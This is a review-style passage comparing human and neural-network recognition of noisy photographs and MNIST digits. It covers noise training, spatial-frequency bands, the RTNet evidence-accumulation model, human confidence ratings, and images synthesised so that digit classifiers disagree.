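Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten dog breeds apart in photographs with added noise or blur. They tested three networks on the same photographs, before and after extra training on noisy or blurred images. People did much better than the networks, even those with extra training. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, whereas the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. Human and network mistakes were not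 significantly correlated.

The size of this gap is uncertain because of how the experiment counted correct answers. Each photograph appeared first at its worst level of distortion and returned at a milder level only if the observer got it wrong. A correct answer also counted for all the milder levels. Someone who guessed at random among the ten breeds would therefore score 10% at the worst of the five levels but 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, at the mildest. A network that kept giving the same answer would stay at 10%, and the original networks tended to choose only one or two breeds when the distortion was strong. Ho-Phuoc describes a second experiment by Dodge and Karam that showed each image for only 100 milliseconds. People again scored higher than the networks, but the scoring rule was the same.

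Geirhos and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by never showing an observer the same photograph twice. Their noise changed each pixel by a random amount up to a fixed limit, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Adding noise with a limit of 0.1 lowered the average accuracy of five people from 80.5% to 75.1%. The same noise lowered the accuracy of three convolutional networks much more: VGG-16, which is widely used, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet from 81.7% to 34.0%, and AlexNet from 70.0% to 19.3%. Two of the three networks were more accurate than people without noise, but all three were far less accurate than people with it.

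A later and larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of degradation, using 82,880 human trials. People and networks did about equally well after changes of colour. People were slightly better at low contrast and clearly better with pixel noise, blur, rotation and several other distortions. As the images got worse, people continued to use all 16 answers about equally often, but the networks did not. One of them, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" to almost every image with strong noise.

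The difference in errors is limited evidence about which features people and networks use. A network that labels every image "bottle" is no longer responding to the object, so its mistakes cannot show which features it uses when it does recognise something. A better test compares people and networks that are about equally accurate in noise, which requires networks that can still recognise noisy images.

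### Training networks on noise

Geirhos and colleagues trained networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, directly on degraded photographs. Each network outperformed people by a wide margin on the degradation it had trained on. Dodge and Karam's networks had still done worse than people after similar training, probably because they learned from only 250 photographs, whereas Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet.

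Training on one degradation rarely helped networks with others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out only one of these two noises. These networks recognised 11% to 14% of objects in the noise left out of their training, while networks trained on it recognised more than 70%.

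Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise both vary independently from pixel to pixel, so a person who relies on a band of fairly coarse detail should find them similar. A network can succeed on one of them with a narrower strategy. For example, it could learn to ignore every pure black or white pixel and use the rest, which works against salt-and-pepper noise but not uniform noise. However, Geirhos and colleagues did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise. They expected people to handle both equally well, based on informal viewing.

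In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) asked whether people and networks find the same kinds of noise difficult. They tested 20 observers and eight networks on 800 photographs mixed with noise. Each pixel was w times the photograph plus 1 − w times the noise, where w is the signal level, so w is 1 for a clean photograph and 0 for pure noise. Some of the noise was white. The rest was spatially correlated, so neighbouring pixels tended to vary together, and it looked like cloudy blotches with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes.

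People reached 50% accuracy at a signal level of 0.255 in white noise and 0.315 in correlated noise, so correlated noise was harder for them. The networks had more trouble with white noise, where they needed a signal level of 0.535, compared with 0.446 in correlated noise. At a signal level of w, the ratio of photograph to noise is w/(1 − w). The networks needed a ratio about 3.4 times as high as people did in white noise and 1.75 times as high in correlated noise.

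White noise should be easier to remove than blotchy noise, because averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels cuts white noise's standard deviation to a quarter but leaves blotches larger than the block. Jang and colleagues concluded that the networks failed to pool information over larger areas when white noise was present. This is surprising because pooling is part of a convolutional network's design. However, training on clean photographs does little to teach the networks to use pooling against noise.

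Jang and colleagues then trained one of the networks, VGG-19, on noisy photographs. Training at a single high noise level made it worse at recognising clean images, but training on a mixture of clean and noisy images did not. The network trained on the mixture had lower thresholds than all 20 observers for both kinds of noise. It also now handled white noise better than correlated noise, as people do.

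Transfer to other types of noise was better than in the 2018 study. Networks trained on Gaussian white noise also performed well on salt-and-pepper noise, and a network trained on both white and correlated noise outperformed the standard version on 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog. But training on white noise alone did not help with correlated noise, or vice versa. Transfer may have been better because Jang and colleagues started with a network that could already recognise clean photographs and kept clean ones in the training mixture, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch.

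### How closely noise-trained networks match people

A network could match human accuracy even if different images were difficult for it. To compare which images were difficult, Jang and colleagues showed 20 people photographs that slowly emerged from white noise. Observers stopped the display when they could name the object, then marked the parts of the image they had relied on. The noise-trained network's threshold for each photograph correlated with the human threshold at r = 0.53, compared with 0.24 for a standard network given the same amount of extra training on clean images.

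Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, which sets the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so the noise-trained network explained about 28% of the variation in human thresholds, out of a possible 88% or so. Training on noise made the network considerably more human-like, but most of what makes one noisy photograph harder for people than another remained unexplained. At high noise levels, only the noise-trained network reliably used the parts of the image that people had marked.

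Jang and colleagues also scanned the brains of eight people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The observers saw 48 images, made up of 16 photographs shown clean, in white noise and in correlated noise. For every pair of images, the researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were. They did the same for the activity in each layer of a network, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The standard and noise-trained networks matched the brain about equally well in their first three layers, but the noise-trained network matched better from the fourth layer on.

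The effect of noise grew from layer to layer in the standard network, but the effect of white noise shrank in the noise-trained network, so its later layers responded to a noisy image of a teapot much as they did to a clean one. Similarly, in the brain recordings, white noise made it harder to tell from activity in early visual areas which object a person was looking at, but made no significant difference in higher areas.

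This agreement supports the view that pooling is part of how people recognize noisy images, but it is weaker evidence that the network and the brain use the same features. Any system that successfully removes noise will respond similarly to clean and noisy versions of an object, and this alone would make its responses more similar to those of a brain that also removes noise.

### People who practise seeing in noise

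When a noise-trained network beats people, it has had practice at the test that they lacked. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, gave people practice too. Over four sessions, 20 observers named 800 objects that emerged gradually from white noise, and after each answer they painted over the regions they had used to decide. The researchers measured the observers' thresholds before and after this practice, using photographs the observers had not seen.

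Before practice, the observers had higher thresholds than six networks trained on the same 800 photographs. The observers improved with practice, and the difference was no longer significant afterward. The superhuman results of 2018 and 2021 may therefore be partly due to unequal practice.

Jang and Tong then tested what people had learned. If practice improves a general ability to filter out noise, it should help with every kind of object. They had 16 people practise with animals and 16 with inanimate objects such as jeeps and teapots. All 16 in the animal group improved on new animals, and 13 of the 16 in the other group improved on new inanimate objects. Neither group improved significantly on the kind it had not practised, but in the inanimate group the difference between practised and unpractised kinds was only marginally significant.

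Networks that had trained only on clean photographs differed from people in that practice with animals helped them a great deal with animals but also somewhat with inanimate objects. Jang and Tong then gave the networks some initial training in mild noise, until they were about as good as people were before practice. After that, training in strong noise helped them mainly with the kind of object they had practised on, as it had in people.

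Jang and Tong propose that people have already learned to tolerate noise in general from experiences such as rain, snow and fog, so practice in the laboratory adds knowledge of how particular objects look in noise. In the networks, these two kinds of learning depended on different layers. The benefit extended to both kinds of object when the researchers allowed only the first four layers of VGG-19 to change, but was largely confined to the practised kind when they allowed only the last seven to change.

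If the same is true of characters, people recognize noisy digits partly because they know digits. This would fit the finding from Pelli's laboratory that people new to an alphabet need practice to match fluent readers. Copying a general noise filter from human vision would then capture only part of what people do.

### The band of detail that networks use

People identify letters in noise mainly through a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied the masking method used for letters to photographs, adding noise to one band at a time. The 14 people tested used a band one octave wide, similar to the band for letters. The 76 networks used bands between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide.

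The highest frequency in the human band is twice the lowest. In the narrowest network band, the highest is about 5 times the lowest. That band belongs to a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. In the widest network band, the highest is about 63 times the lowest, which covers nearly the whole range tested. Noise that is too fine or too coarse to disrupt human recognition can therefore still disrupt a network's.

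The exact widths are less certain than the direction of the difference. Neighbouring noise bands were an octave apart, which is too coarse to locate the edges of a one-octave band precisely. The noise also never exceeded a standard deviation of 0.16, so noise at frequencies where people were only slightly vulnerable would have appeared to have no effect, making the human band look narrower than it is.

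Subramanian and colleagues compared these bands with shape bias, the tendency to recognise objects by outline rather than surface texture. The test uses images that combine, for example, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People choose the shape 99% of the time, while most of the networks did so 10% to 20% of the time. Networks with narrower bands relied more on shape, and band width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks. Adding the centre of the band and the peak sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%.

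The results so far support the idea that human-like features make a machine more robust, but those for adversarial perturbations count against it. Subramanian and colleagues attacked every network in up to 32 steps under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1. Among adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands resisted the attacks better. Giving one design, ResNet-50, more adversarial training made it more resistant and also widened its band, which was already wider than the human one.

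Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. That is plausible for random noise, since a narrower band lets in less of it. But their data provide little evidence that it helps against attacks, and they acknowledge that the relation between band width and robustness may not be causal. A designer who wants both a human-like band and resistance to attack can't assume that training for one will produce the other.

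### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Many recent vision models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the web. Li and colleagues point out that such collections already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Noise is therefore no longer out-of-distribution (of a kind absent from the training data), and good performance on noisy photographs may show only that a model was trained on similar noise.

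Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with geometric shapes, and a third alternates bright and dark squares across it. They collected 11,400 trials from 19 people and tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best models matched or outperformed the best people. The six distortions do not include random noise, so the study does not directly measure the gap between people and models on noisy images. But the best models probably no longer trail people there either, since their training images contain noise and they have already caught up on distortions those images lack.

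Models that handle both images and text did far worse than people on a test with digits. In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) hid two-digit numbers in patterns of coloured dots, like the plates used to test for colour blindness. Sixteen volunteers read 99.4% of the numbers correctly. GPT-4.1, the best of nine general-purpose models, read 33.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4%. Both models read every number correctly when it appeared in plain white on black, so they could recognise the digits but could not reliably separate them from the dots. Including up to five solved examples in the request made little difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy.

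Machines could do better on this test than the models the volunteers were compared with. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 96.5% after further training on 2,000 of the dot patterns. The general-purpose models in the test have since had more capable successors, so their scores show only what such models could do in early 2025. The coloured dots also test the ability to group similar colours, which white noise on an MNIST digit does not require.

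Other recent benchmarks test related skills. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) reports that people were almost perfect at basic recognition of linguistic and chemical symbols and that even the best models did much worse, though the difficulty did not come from noise. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (2025) found that models which describe clean images well do not necessarily describe noisy ones well. In *DistortBench* (2026), people had to name the distortion rather than the object. Their majority answer was right for only 6 of 16 images with white noise, so people can evidently recognise what a noisy image shows without being able to identify the type of noise.

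### Architecture, experience and task

The human advantage over networks trained on clean photographs could come from the brain's architecture, from broader experience, or from the task each system learned. Architecture cannot fully explain performance on familiar noise, because the same network design can do worse or better than people depending on its training. It could still affect how well a system copes with unfamiliar noise. People in the 2018 study handled many distortions at first sight that they were very unlikely to have seen in daily life. Feedback within the brain may have helped them, since the short displays in these experiments limit it but may not eliminate it.

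Experience has the most direct support. Mild noise in training gave networks both human-like thresholds and a human-like pattern of further learning. Jang and colleagues also cite evidence that children get much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five. But the network results show only that experience is enough to make a network robust, not that people became robust in the same way, and nobody has compared people who grew up with and without rain and fog. The success of web-trained models is even harder to interpret, because they often differ from older networks in size and design as well as training data.

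The task matters because it determines which details are worth learning. A network that has to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog benefits from fine texture, which white noise destroys first. Recognizing faces depends more on coarse detail. In *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance*, Jeon, Parde and Tong (2024) tested how well people and a face-trained AlexNet could identify ten celebrities in white noise. People needed a signal level of 0.17 and the network 0.25, compared with 0.26 and 0.5 for objects. The network therefore needed an image-to-noise ratio about 1.6 times as high as people did for faces, and 2.8 times as high for objects.

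The two experiments used different numbers of categories and different networks, so comparing them is only suggestive. If the task explains the difference in their results, studies of photographs overstate the human advantage for digits. People identify letters from fairly coarse detail, and MNIST digits have almost no surface texture for a network to learn instead of shape.

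## Models of how people decide which noisy digit they saw

Response times, confidence ratings and changes of mind show more about a decision than accuracy alone. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) recorded all three for noisy MNIST digits and compared the results with those of RTNet, a neural network they had designed to make decisions as people do. RTNet implements evidence accumulation, one of the four accounts of recognition, in a program that works on real images.

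### Sixty people and 480 noisy digits

The experiment used 480 images of the digits 1 to 8 from MNIST's test set. With eight possible answers, the 60 participants could keep a finger on each key and respond without looking down. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds. Participants pressed the key for the digit they thought they had seen, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4, with no deadline for either response. The instructions stressed speed in half of the blocks and accuracy in the other half.

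Rafiei and colleagues added a random amount of noise to each pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The amount was between 0 and 0.5 for easy images and between 0 and 0.8 for difficult ones. They had already tripled the digits' width and height, so nine pixels, each with its own noise, covered each original MNIST pixel. Averaging those nine pixels would remove much of the noise, so the same range of noise would degrade an ordinary 28-by-28 image more.

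Every participant saw each image twice, once in each half of the experiment, and on average gave a different answer the second time for 36% of the images. For a conventional classifier this figure would be 0%, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. A person who answered "3" on 80% of looks at an image and "8" on the other 20% would give different answers on two looks 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), which is slightly more consistent than the participants were.

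Some of the errors people make on noisy digits therefore come from the observer rather than the image. Participants changed their answers more often when the image was difficult. This could be because noise inside the observer grows with the static on the screen, or because constant internal noise changes an answer more easily when the evidence is weak. Rafiei and colleagues add that lapses of attention and the influence of earlier trials probably contributed. Practice between the two halves may also have changed some answers.

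Time pressure also made participants less consistent. They answered much sooner, but their accuracy fell only slightly. This small drop fits Pelli and Farell's report that efficiency for letters hardly depends on viewing time.

### How RTNet reaches an answer

RTNet is based on AlexNet, which has eight layers of adjustable weights. It is a Bayesian neural network, meaning that each weight has a probability distribution instead of the single fixed value used in an ordinary network. Drawing one value from every distribution produces a complete network, which is slightly different each time.

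Ideally, training would find these distributions using Bayes' rule, as p(w | data), the probability of the weights w given the training images and their labels, but an exact calculation would have to cover every possible setting of the weights. Rafiei and colleagues used a standard approximation, which starts with a simple distribution q(w) and adjusts it to maximise the average of log p(w, data) − log q(w) for weights drawn from q. Log p(w, data) is high when the weights are plausible and fit the training data well, while subtracting log q(w) favours a wide spread. As a result, weights that matter little to the answer can vary a lot, but critical ones must stay close to a single value. In early versions, Rafiei and colleagues added the same amount of randomness to every weight, and accumulating evidence often did not improve accuracy.

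After training, RTNet processes an image in four steps:

1. Draw a value for every weight, which gives one complete network.
2. Run the image through that network and convert the output into eight positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each digit.
3. Add each number to a running total for its digit.
4. If any total has reached a threshold k, answer with that digit. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the same image.

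RTNet's response time is the number of rounds it needs. Its confidence is the gap between the largest total and the second largest.

The following numbers are invented to show the process with only three digits. The image is a noisy 3, and the threshold is 2.

| Round | Output for 3 | Output for 5 | Output for 8 | Total for 3 | Total for 5 | Total for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
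| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

RTNet outputs "3" after four rounds, with a confidence of 2.1 − 1.4, or 0.7. With a threshold of 1, it would have output "8" after two rounds, with a confidence of 0.2. A lower threshold makes answers faster but more dependent on chance, which is how RTNet models people under pressure to be fast. A second run on the same image would draw different weights and might produce a different answer.

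Rafiei and colleagues set the threshold at 3 to match the speed instructions and at 6 to match the accuracy instructions. They report that RTNet took 6.5 rounds on average, with a range from 1 to 35. The minimum of 1 does not fit their description of the model, because outputs that never exceed 1 need at least three rounds to total 3.

### How well RTNet predicts people

To match the 60 participants, Rafiei and colleagues trained 60 copies of RTNet from different starting points. They did the same with three other networks that can use more or less computation on an image. In CNet, signals take time to pass from one block of layers to the next, so early answers rest on incomplete processing. BLNet is a recurrent network in which each layer also receives its own previous output. MSDNet has a classifier after every layer and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough.

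RTNet gave different answers to the same image on 20% of trials, compared with 36% for people. Widening its weight distributions would raise this figure, but Rafiei and colleagues did not try to match the human level. The other three networks never changed their answers at a fixed threshold.

RTNet also reproduced the main patterns in human response times and confidence. Like people, it was slower and less confident when it was wrong, and its response times had a long tail of slow answers. All 60 people took longer over difficult images, as did 58 copies of RTNet and 59 of BLNet, but only 36 copies of MSDNet and 23 of CNet. Unlike people, MSDNet was also faster when it was wrong.

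Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this success is hardly surprising, because they based RTNet on psychological models that already produce these patterns. But those older models can't take an image as input, so they can't predict which digits people will find hard. To test whether the networks could, Rafiei and colleagues correlated each person's results, image by image, with the average results of a network's 60 copies. They estimated the noise ceiling by correlating each person's results with those of the other 59 people. The table gives each network's correlation as a percentage of that ceiling.

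| Network | What takes extra time | Accuracy | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | Sampling more networks | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| CNet | Waiting for delayed signals | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |
| BLNet | Feeding layers their own output | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | Using more layers | 16.1% | 50% | 51.3% |

RTNet predicts people best on all three measures. Because MSDNet also uses AlexNet's layers, much of RTNet's lead over it probably comes from sampling and accumulation. The size of the lead in accuracy is less certain because the accuracy results for CNet and MSDNet are identical down to the test statistics, which may be a copying error.

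Squaring RTNet's percentages shows that it accounts for roughly 39% of the explainable variation in accuracy, 63% in response time and 42% in confidence. Some of this comes from the difference between easy and difficult images. When Rafiei and colleagues analysed each combination of difficulty and instructions separately, RTNet still predicted people's behaviour on individual images and never did significantly worse than any other network tested. But its predictions of confidence were no longer significantly better than those of BLNet or MSDNet.

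Even a close match between RTNet and human behavior would reveal more about how people decide than about which features they use. RTNet's design does not make its evidence depend on stroke endings or on the band of spatial frequencies that people use. It could match human response times using different features if those features made the same images difficult.

The study also does not show that RTNet tolerates noise as well as people do, because Rafiei and colleagues adjusted the noise for each network until its accuracy matched human accuracy. The noise ranges for RTNet were 2.1 wide for easy images and 4.1 wide for difficult ones, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 for people. Rafiei and colleagues do not say whether the two scales are the same. If they are, these numbers would mean that RTNet tolerates much more noise than people do.

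Comparing RTNet with MSDNet is safer because both received images of the same size, prepared in the same way. MSDNet reached roughly human accuracy with noise ranges of 1.9 and 3.0, somewhat narrower than RTNet's. This is weak evidence that combining many sampled networks may help against random noise, since the two networks also differed in training and Rafiei and colleagues matched their accuracy only approximately.

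### Confidence and differences between people

A classifier that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can refer the image for help instead of guessing. On noisy digits, people's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether their answers are correct. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings of the same 60 people. Average confidence on difficult images was 3.39 for correct answers and 2.74 for wrong ones. The gap was wider on easy images, where the averages were 3.66 and 2.68.

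Shekhar and colleagues used RTNet to compare seven accounts of how people arrive at these confidence ratings. In three, confidence depends on the raw evidence for the chosen digit alone, on that evidence relative to the evidence for all the digits, or on the gap in evidence between the top two digits. The other four first convert the evidence into probabilities. Confidence is then the probability of the chosen digit, its lead over the runner-up, its lead over the average of the other digits, or a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the digits.

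The gap in raw evidence between the top two digits fitted people's confidence best. Shekhar and colleagues measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower scores are better and a difference of d makes the lower-scoring account e^(d/2) times as likely as the other. The next best account, based on the top digit's lead over the average of the other digits, scored 11.6 points higher, making it about 337 times less likely. A prominent theory that bases confidence on the probability of the chosen digit scored 80.6 points higher than the best account.

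If the total for "3" is 6 when RTNet stops, the total for "8" might be 5.5, or no other digit might have more than 1. The evidence for "3" is the same in both cases, but the gap to the next digit is 0.5 in the first and at least 5 in the second, and a person would presumably feel surer in the second. RTNet's stopping rule may make this comparison unfair to the account based on the chosen digit alone. The winning total is always just above the threshold when RTNet stops, so it hardly varies from image to image, but people may stop differently.

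All seven accounts wrongly predicted that people would be more confident when told to aim for accuracy. The best-fitting one predicted a rise from 3.16 to 3.58, but the actual ratings were 3.31 and 3.33, which do not differ significantly. RTNet needs a higher threshold to reproduce careful responses, and this leaves room for a larger gap between the totals. Either people adjust their ratings to the instructions or they become more careful in some way that RTNet does not capture.

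A designer can easily calculate the gap between the top two totals, and a small gap could warn of a mistake on ordinary noisy digits. The gap is less reliable under attack, because an attacker can try to widen it in favour of the wrong digit. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, it misclassified most digits with very high confidence.

People also differ in how they decide. In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer*, Higashi (2026) used the same data to predict one person's answers under new conditions. His system summarises a person's answers and response times in one condition, such as easy images under speed pressure, as a short list of numbers. These numbers set the weights of a small network that predicts the person's answers in another condition. The predictions reproduced some personal weaknesses, including one participant's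 trouble with 1s and another's with 6s and 7s.

Higashi kept RTNet's sampled networks as the visual stage but replaced the running totals with a recurrent network of four units. Even without any information about the individual, this version predicted people's choices better than RTNet did, so RTNet's simple addition is not the best available description of how people combine evidence over time. But the comparison favours Higashi's network, which had learned from other participants' answers to the same images before predicting a new person's choices. RTNet had never learned from human answers to individual images.

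Higashi's system used the same visual stage for everyone, so his results show that differences in the decision stage can account for much of the variation between people. They cannot show that people see noisy digits in the same way, because he assumed this. If the assumption is right, designers can look for one set of human features to copy, even though people disagree about particular digits.

### What more processing time could add to a classifier

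The benefit of repeated sampling depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose that, for images of a 3, a classifier's score favours "3" over "8" by 1.5 on average. The static on each image shifts this score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights drawn at random for each sample add an independent error with the same standard deviation. The classifier is correct if its score, averaged over samples, is above zero.

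With one sample, the combined standard deviation is √2, and the classifier is right 86% of the time. Averaging four samples divides the variance from the weights by four but leaves the error from the static unchanged, so accuracy rises to 91%. More samples cannot raise it above 93%. The classifier could have reached 93% without repeated sampling by using a fixed set of average weights, because repetition here only removes noise that the classifier itself added.

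If each sample has fresh static, as in successive frames from a camera in poor light, both errors shrink and accuracy after four samples is 98%.

A recurrent network trained on noisy MNIST digits behaved in much the same way. In *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks*, Quax and van Gerven (2018) either kept the same noise pattern throughout a trial or changed it at every time step. Extra time steps helped a lot when the pattern changed, and more so at higher noise levels, but did not help when it stayed the same, even when there was a lot of noise.

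Quax and van Gerven also trained a network to decide when to stop. At each step it could choose between two digits or take another look, and it learned to take more looks when the noise was stronger. A version trained at only two noise levels, 0% and 75%, also worked at the levels in between and at noise above 75%. Designers can use such a network to spend less computation on clear digits without estimating the noise separately.

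The noise in Rafiei and colleagues' images did not change during a trial, which may explain why people gained so little accuracy from taking longer.

A deep network may gain more from repeated sampling than this simple calculation suggests. Averaging the outputs of many deep networks differs from running one network with average weights, and can cancel errors if the sampled networks make different mistakes on the same image. A designer would have to compare RTNet with a conventional AlexNet on the same noisy digits to find out whether sampling is worth the extra computation.

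Besides repeating its processing, a network can send feedback from later layers to earlier ones, which might help it reinterpret a fixed noisy image, as some accounts of human vision propose. Roest and Ramakrishnan, in *Feedback neural networks best explain human object recognition on degraded images*, trained small networks on MNIST at each of 12 noise levels. With strong noise, feedback to the input layer raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.5%. With the weakest noise, it lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 92.8%. The feedback network also had connections that the ordinary one lacked, and these may account for some of the gain.

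Roest and Ramakrishnan found that feedback networks matched people better than an ordinary network did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.81, but the evidence is weak. They tested only five people, who judged whether a particular digit was present rather than naming the digit. One of the feedback networks had trained on noisy digits, while the ordinary network had trained only on clean ones. Training on noise can by itself make a network more human-like, so feedback may explain little of the higher correlation.

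Tests on photographs show that extra steps do not make up for a lack of noise tolerance. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) asked 148 people to identify photographs when a beep sounded, 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after each image appeared. Without a fixed response time, people take longer over harder images, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

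People and most of the networks became more accurate with more time. But on noisy or blurred photographs, the peak accuracy of the best networks fell to as little as 20% of what people achieved without time pressure, whereas people's peak in the timed trials never fell below 40%. CNet matched people best, although it had predicted response times to digits poorly, and a recurrent network matched them worst. CNet's contrasting results suggest that a network's resemblance to human timing depends heavily on the task. Subramanian and colleagues did not test RTNet.

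An attacker's change to an image stays the same however many times the classifier samples its weights. In the earlier linear example, changing each pixel by 0.1 against weights of +1 or −1 lowered the score by 78.4. Suppose each weight varies randomly around its value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same attack lowers the score by 78.4 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 between samples. Accumulating evidence averages out this variation, so the classifier chooses the wrong digit more consistently.

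Random weights might make it harder to find a good attack on a deep network, and engineers have tried random units as a defence for this reason. Rafiei and colleagues report no test of RTNet against an attacker, so its resemblance to human decisions is not yet evidence that it would resist attacks.

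## Images synthesised to make digit classifiers disagree

RTNet and its rivals were tested on how well they predicted people's answers to noisy versions of ordinary digits. A stricter test uses images on which the candidate models give different answers, so that a person's answer can match at most one of them. Few ordinary test digits meet this condition, because two classifiers can disagree about a digit only if at least one is wrong, and good classifiers are rarely wrong on MNIST. If one network misclassifies 47 of the 10,000 test images and another misclassifies 24, they can disagree on at most 71 images, and on fewer if they misclassify some of the same ones. A random sample of 100 test digits would probably contain no more than one image on which they disagree.

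Higher accuracy does not show that a network sees more like a person, either. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a hypothetical network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This would work because owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with other equipment. The network would agree with people on most such photographs but use a feature people cannot see.

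Golan and colleagues synthesised images that two models clearly classify as different digits. People's responses to these images are evidence against at least one model, and against both if people see neither digit. In an ordinary adversarial attack, researchers assume that the altered image still shows the original digit, which may be false if the change is large. Golan and colleagues did not need to assume a correct label, because people judged the finished images.

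### The score and the climb from noise

Each model in the study gives every digit its own probability of being present. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a model can detect two digits in an image or none. For models A and B and digits a and b, the image's score is

min{pA(a), 1 − pA(b), pB(b), 1 − pB(a)},

where pA(a) is the probability that digit a is present according to model A. The score is high only if A detects a but not b, while B detects b but not a.

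Suppose a is 7 and b is 3. Model A gives 0.95 to the 7 and 0.10 to the 3, while model B gives 0.80 to the 3 and 0.30 to the 7. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, so the score is 0.70, just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. If B gave only 0.15 to the 7, the score would be 0.80. The subtracted terms lower the score for images in which a model detects both digits. If both models gave 0.9 to both digits, they would agree completely, but the score without those terms, min{pA(a), pB(b)}, would be 0.9. The full score would be 0.1.

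The synthesis starts with a 28-by-28 image in which every pixel has a random grey level. For each pixel, a program calculates the score with that pixel lighter by h and darker by h, then divides the difference by 2h to estimate how the score depends on the pixel. This takes 1,568 evaluations for all 784 pixels. The program then changes all the pixels together in the direction that raises the score, tries several step sizes, and repeats the process from the new image.

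At first h covers the whole range of brightness, which helps the climb get past small irregularities in the score. The program later halves h repeatedly, down to 1/256. The program also replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, so that all four terms, not just the lowest, influence the early steps. If the climb ends below 0.85, the program starts again from new noise, for up to five attempts. In one example, 373 steps turned static into an image that one model classified as a 7 and another as a 3.

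The climb can fail, and it must fail if both models associate exactly the same images with the two digits. An advantage of starting from noise is that any digit people see in the finished image comes from the models rather than the experimenters.

### Nine digit models and thirty people

Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained on MNIST. Six were discriminative: a small version of VGG-16, the same design with extra training on non-digits such as letters and scrambled digits, a capsule network, a predictive coding network, and two adversarially trained networks, one with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 bound of 2.0.

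The other three models judge how well each digit accounts for the image. The first is the same capsule network, except that its final step redraws the image as each of the ten digits and compares the results with the original. The second, a kernel density model, in effect measures how close the image's pixels are to those of stored training digits. The third, the analysis-by-synthesis model, has a separate generative network for each digit and compares how well these networks explain the image.

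Images synthesised to make two discriminative models disagree were mostly unrecognisable to people, although each network confidently detected a digit. Extra training on non-digits did not prevent this. Images made with the ℓ2-trained network contained traces of legible digits, which tended to match what that network detected. When a discriminative model was paired with the redrawing capsule network or either generative model, the image was almost always a legible digit, and people read it as the digit that the capsule network or generative model detected.

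Golan and colleagues chose 20 images for each of the 36 pairs of models, making 720, and added 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Thirty people each rated all 820 images online. For each image, they used a five-point scale from 0% to 100% to rate the probability that each of the ten digits was present, and they could rate several digits highly or none. They received no feedback. Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's 8,200 ratings with each model's probabilities. The table shows the correlations averaged over the 30 people.

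| Model | MNIST test error | All images | Synthesised images | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Small VGG with non-digit training | 0.59% | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 1.47% | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 1.07% | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
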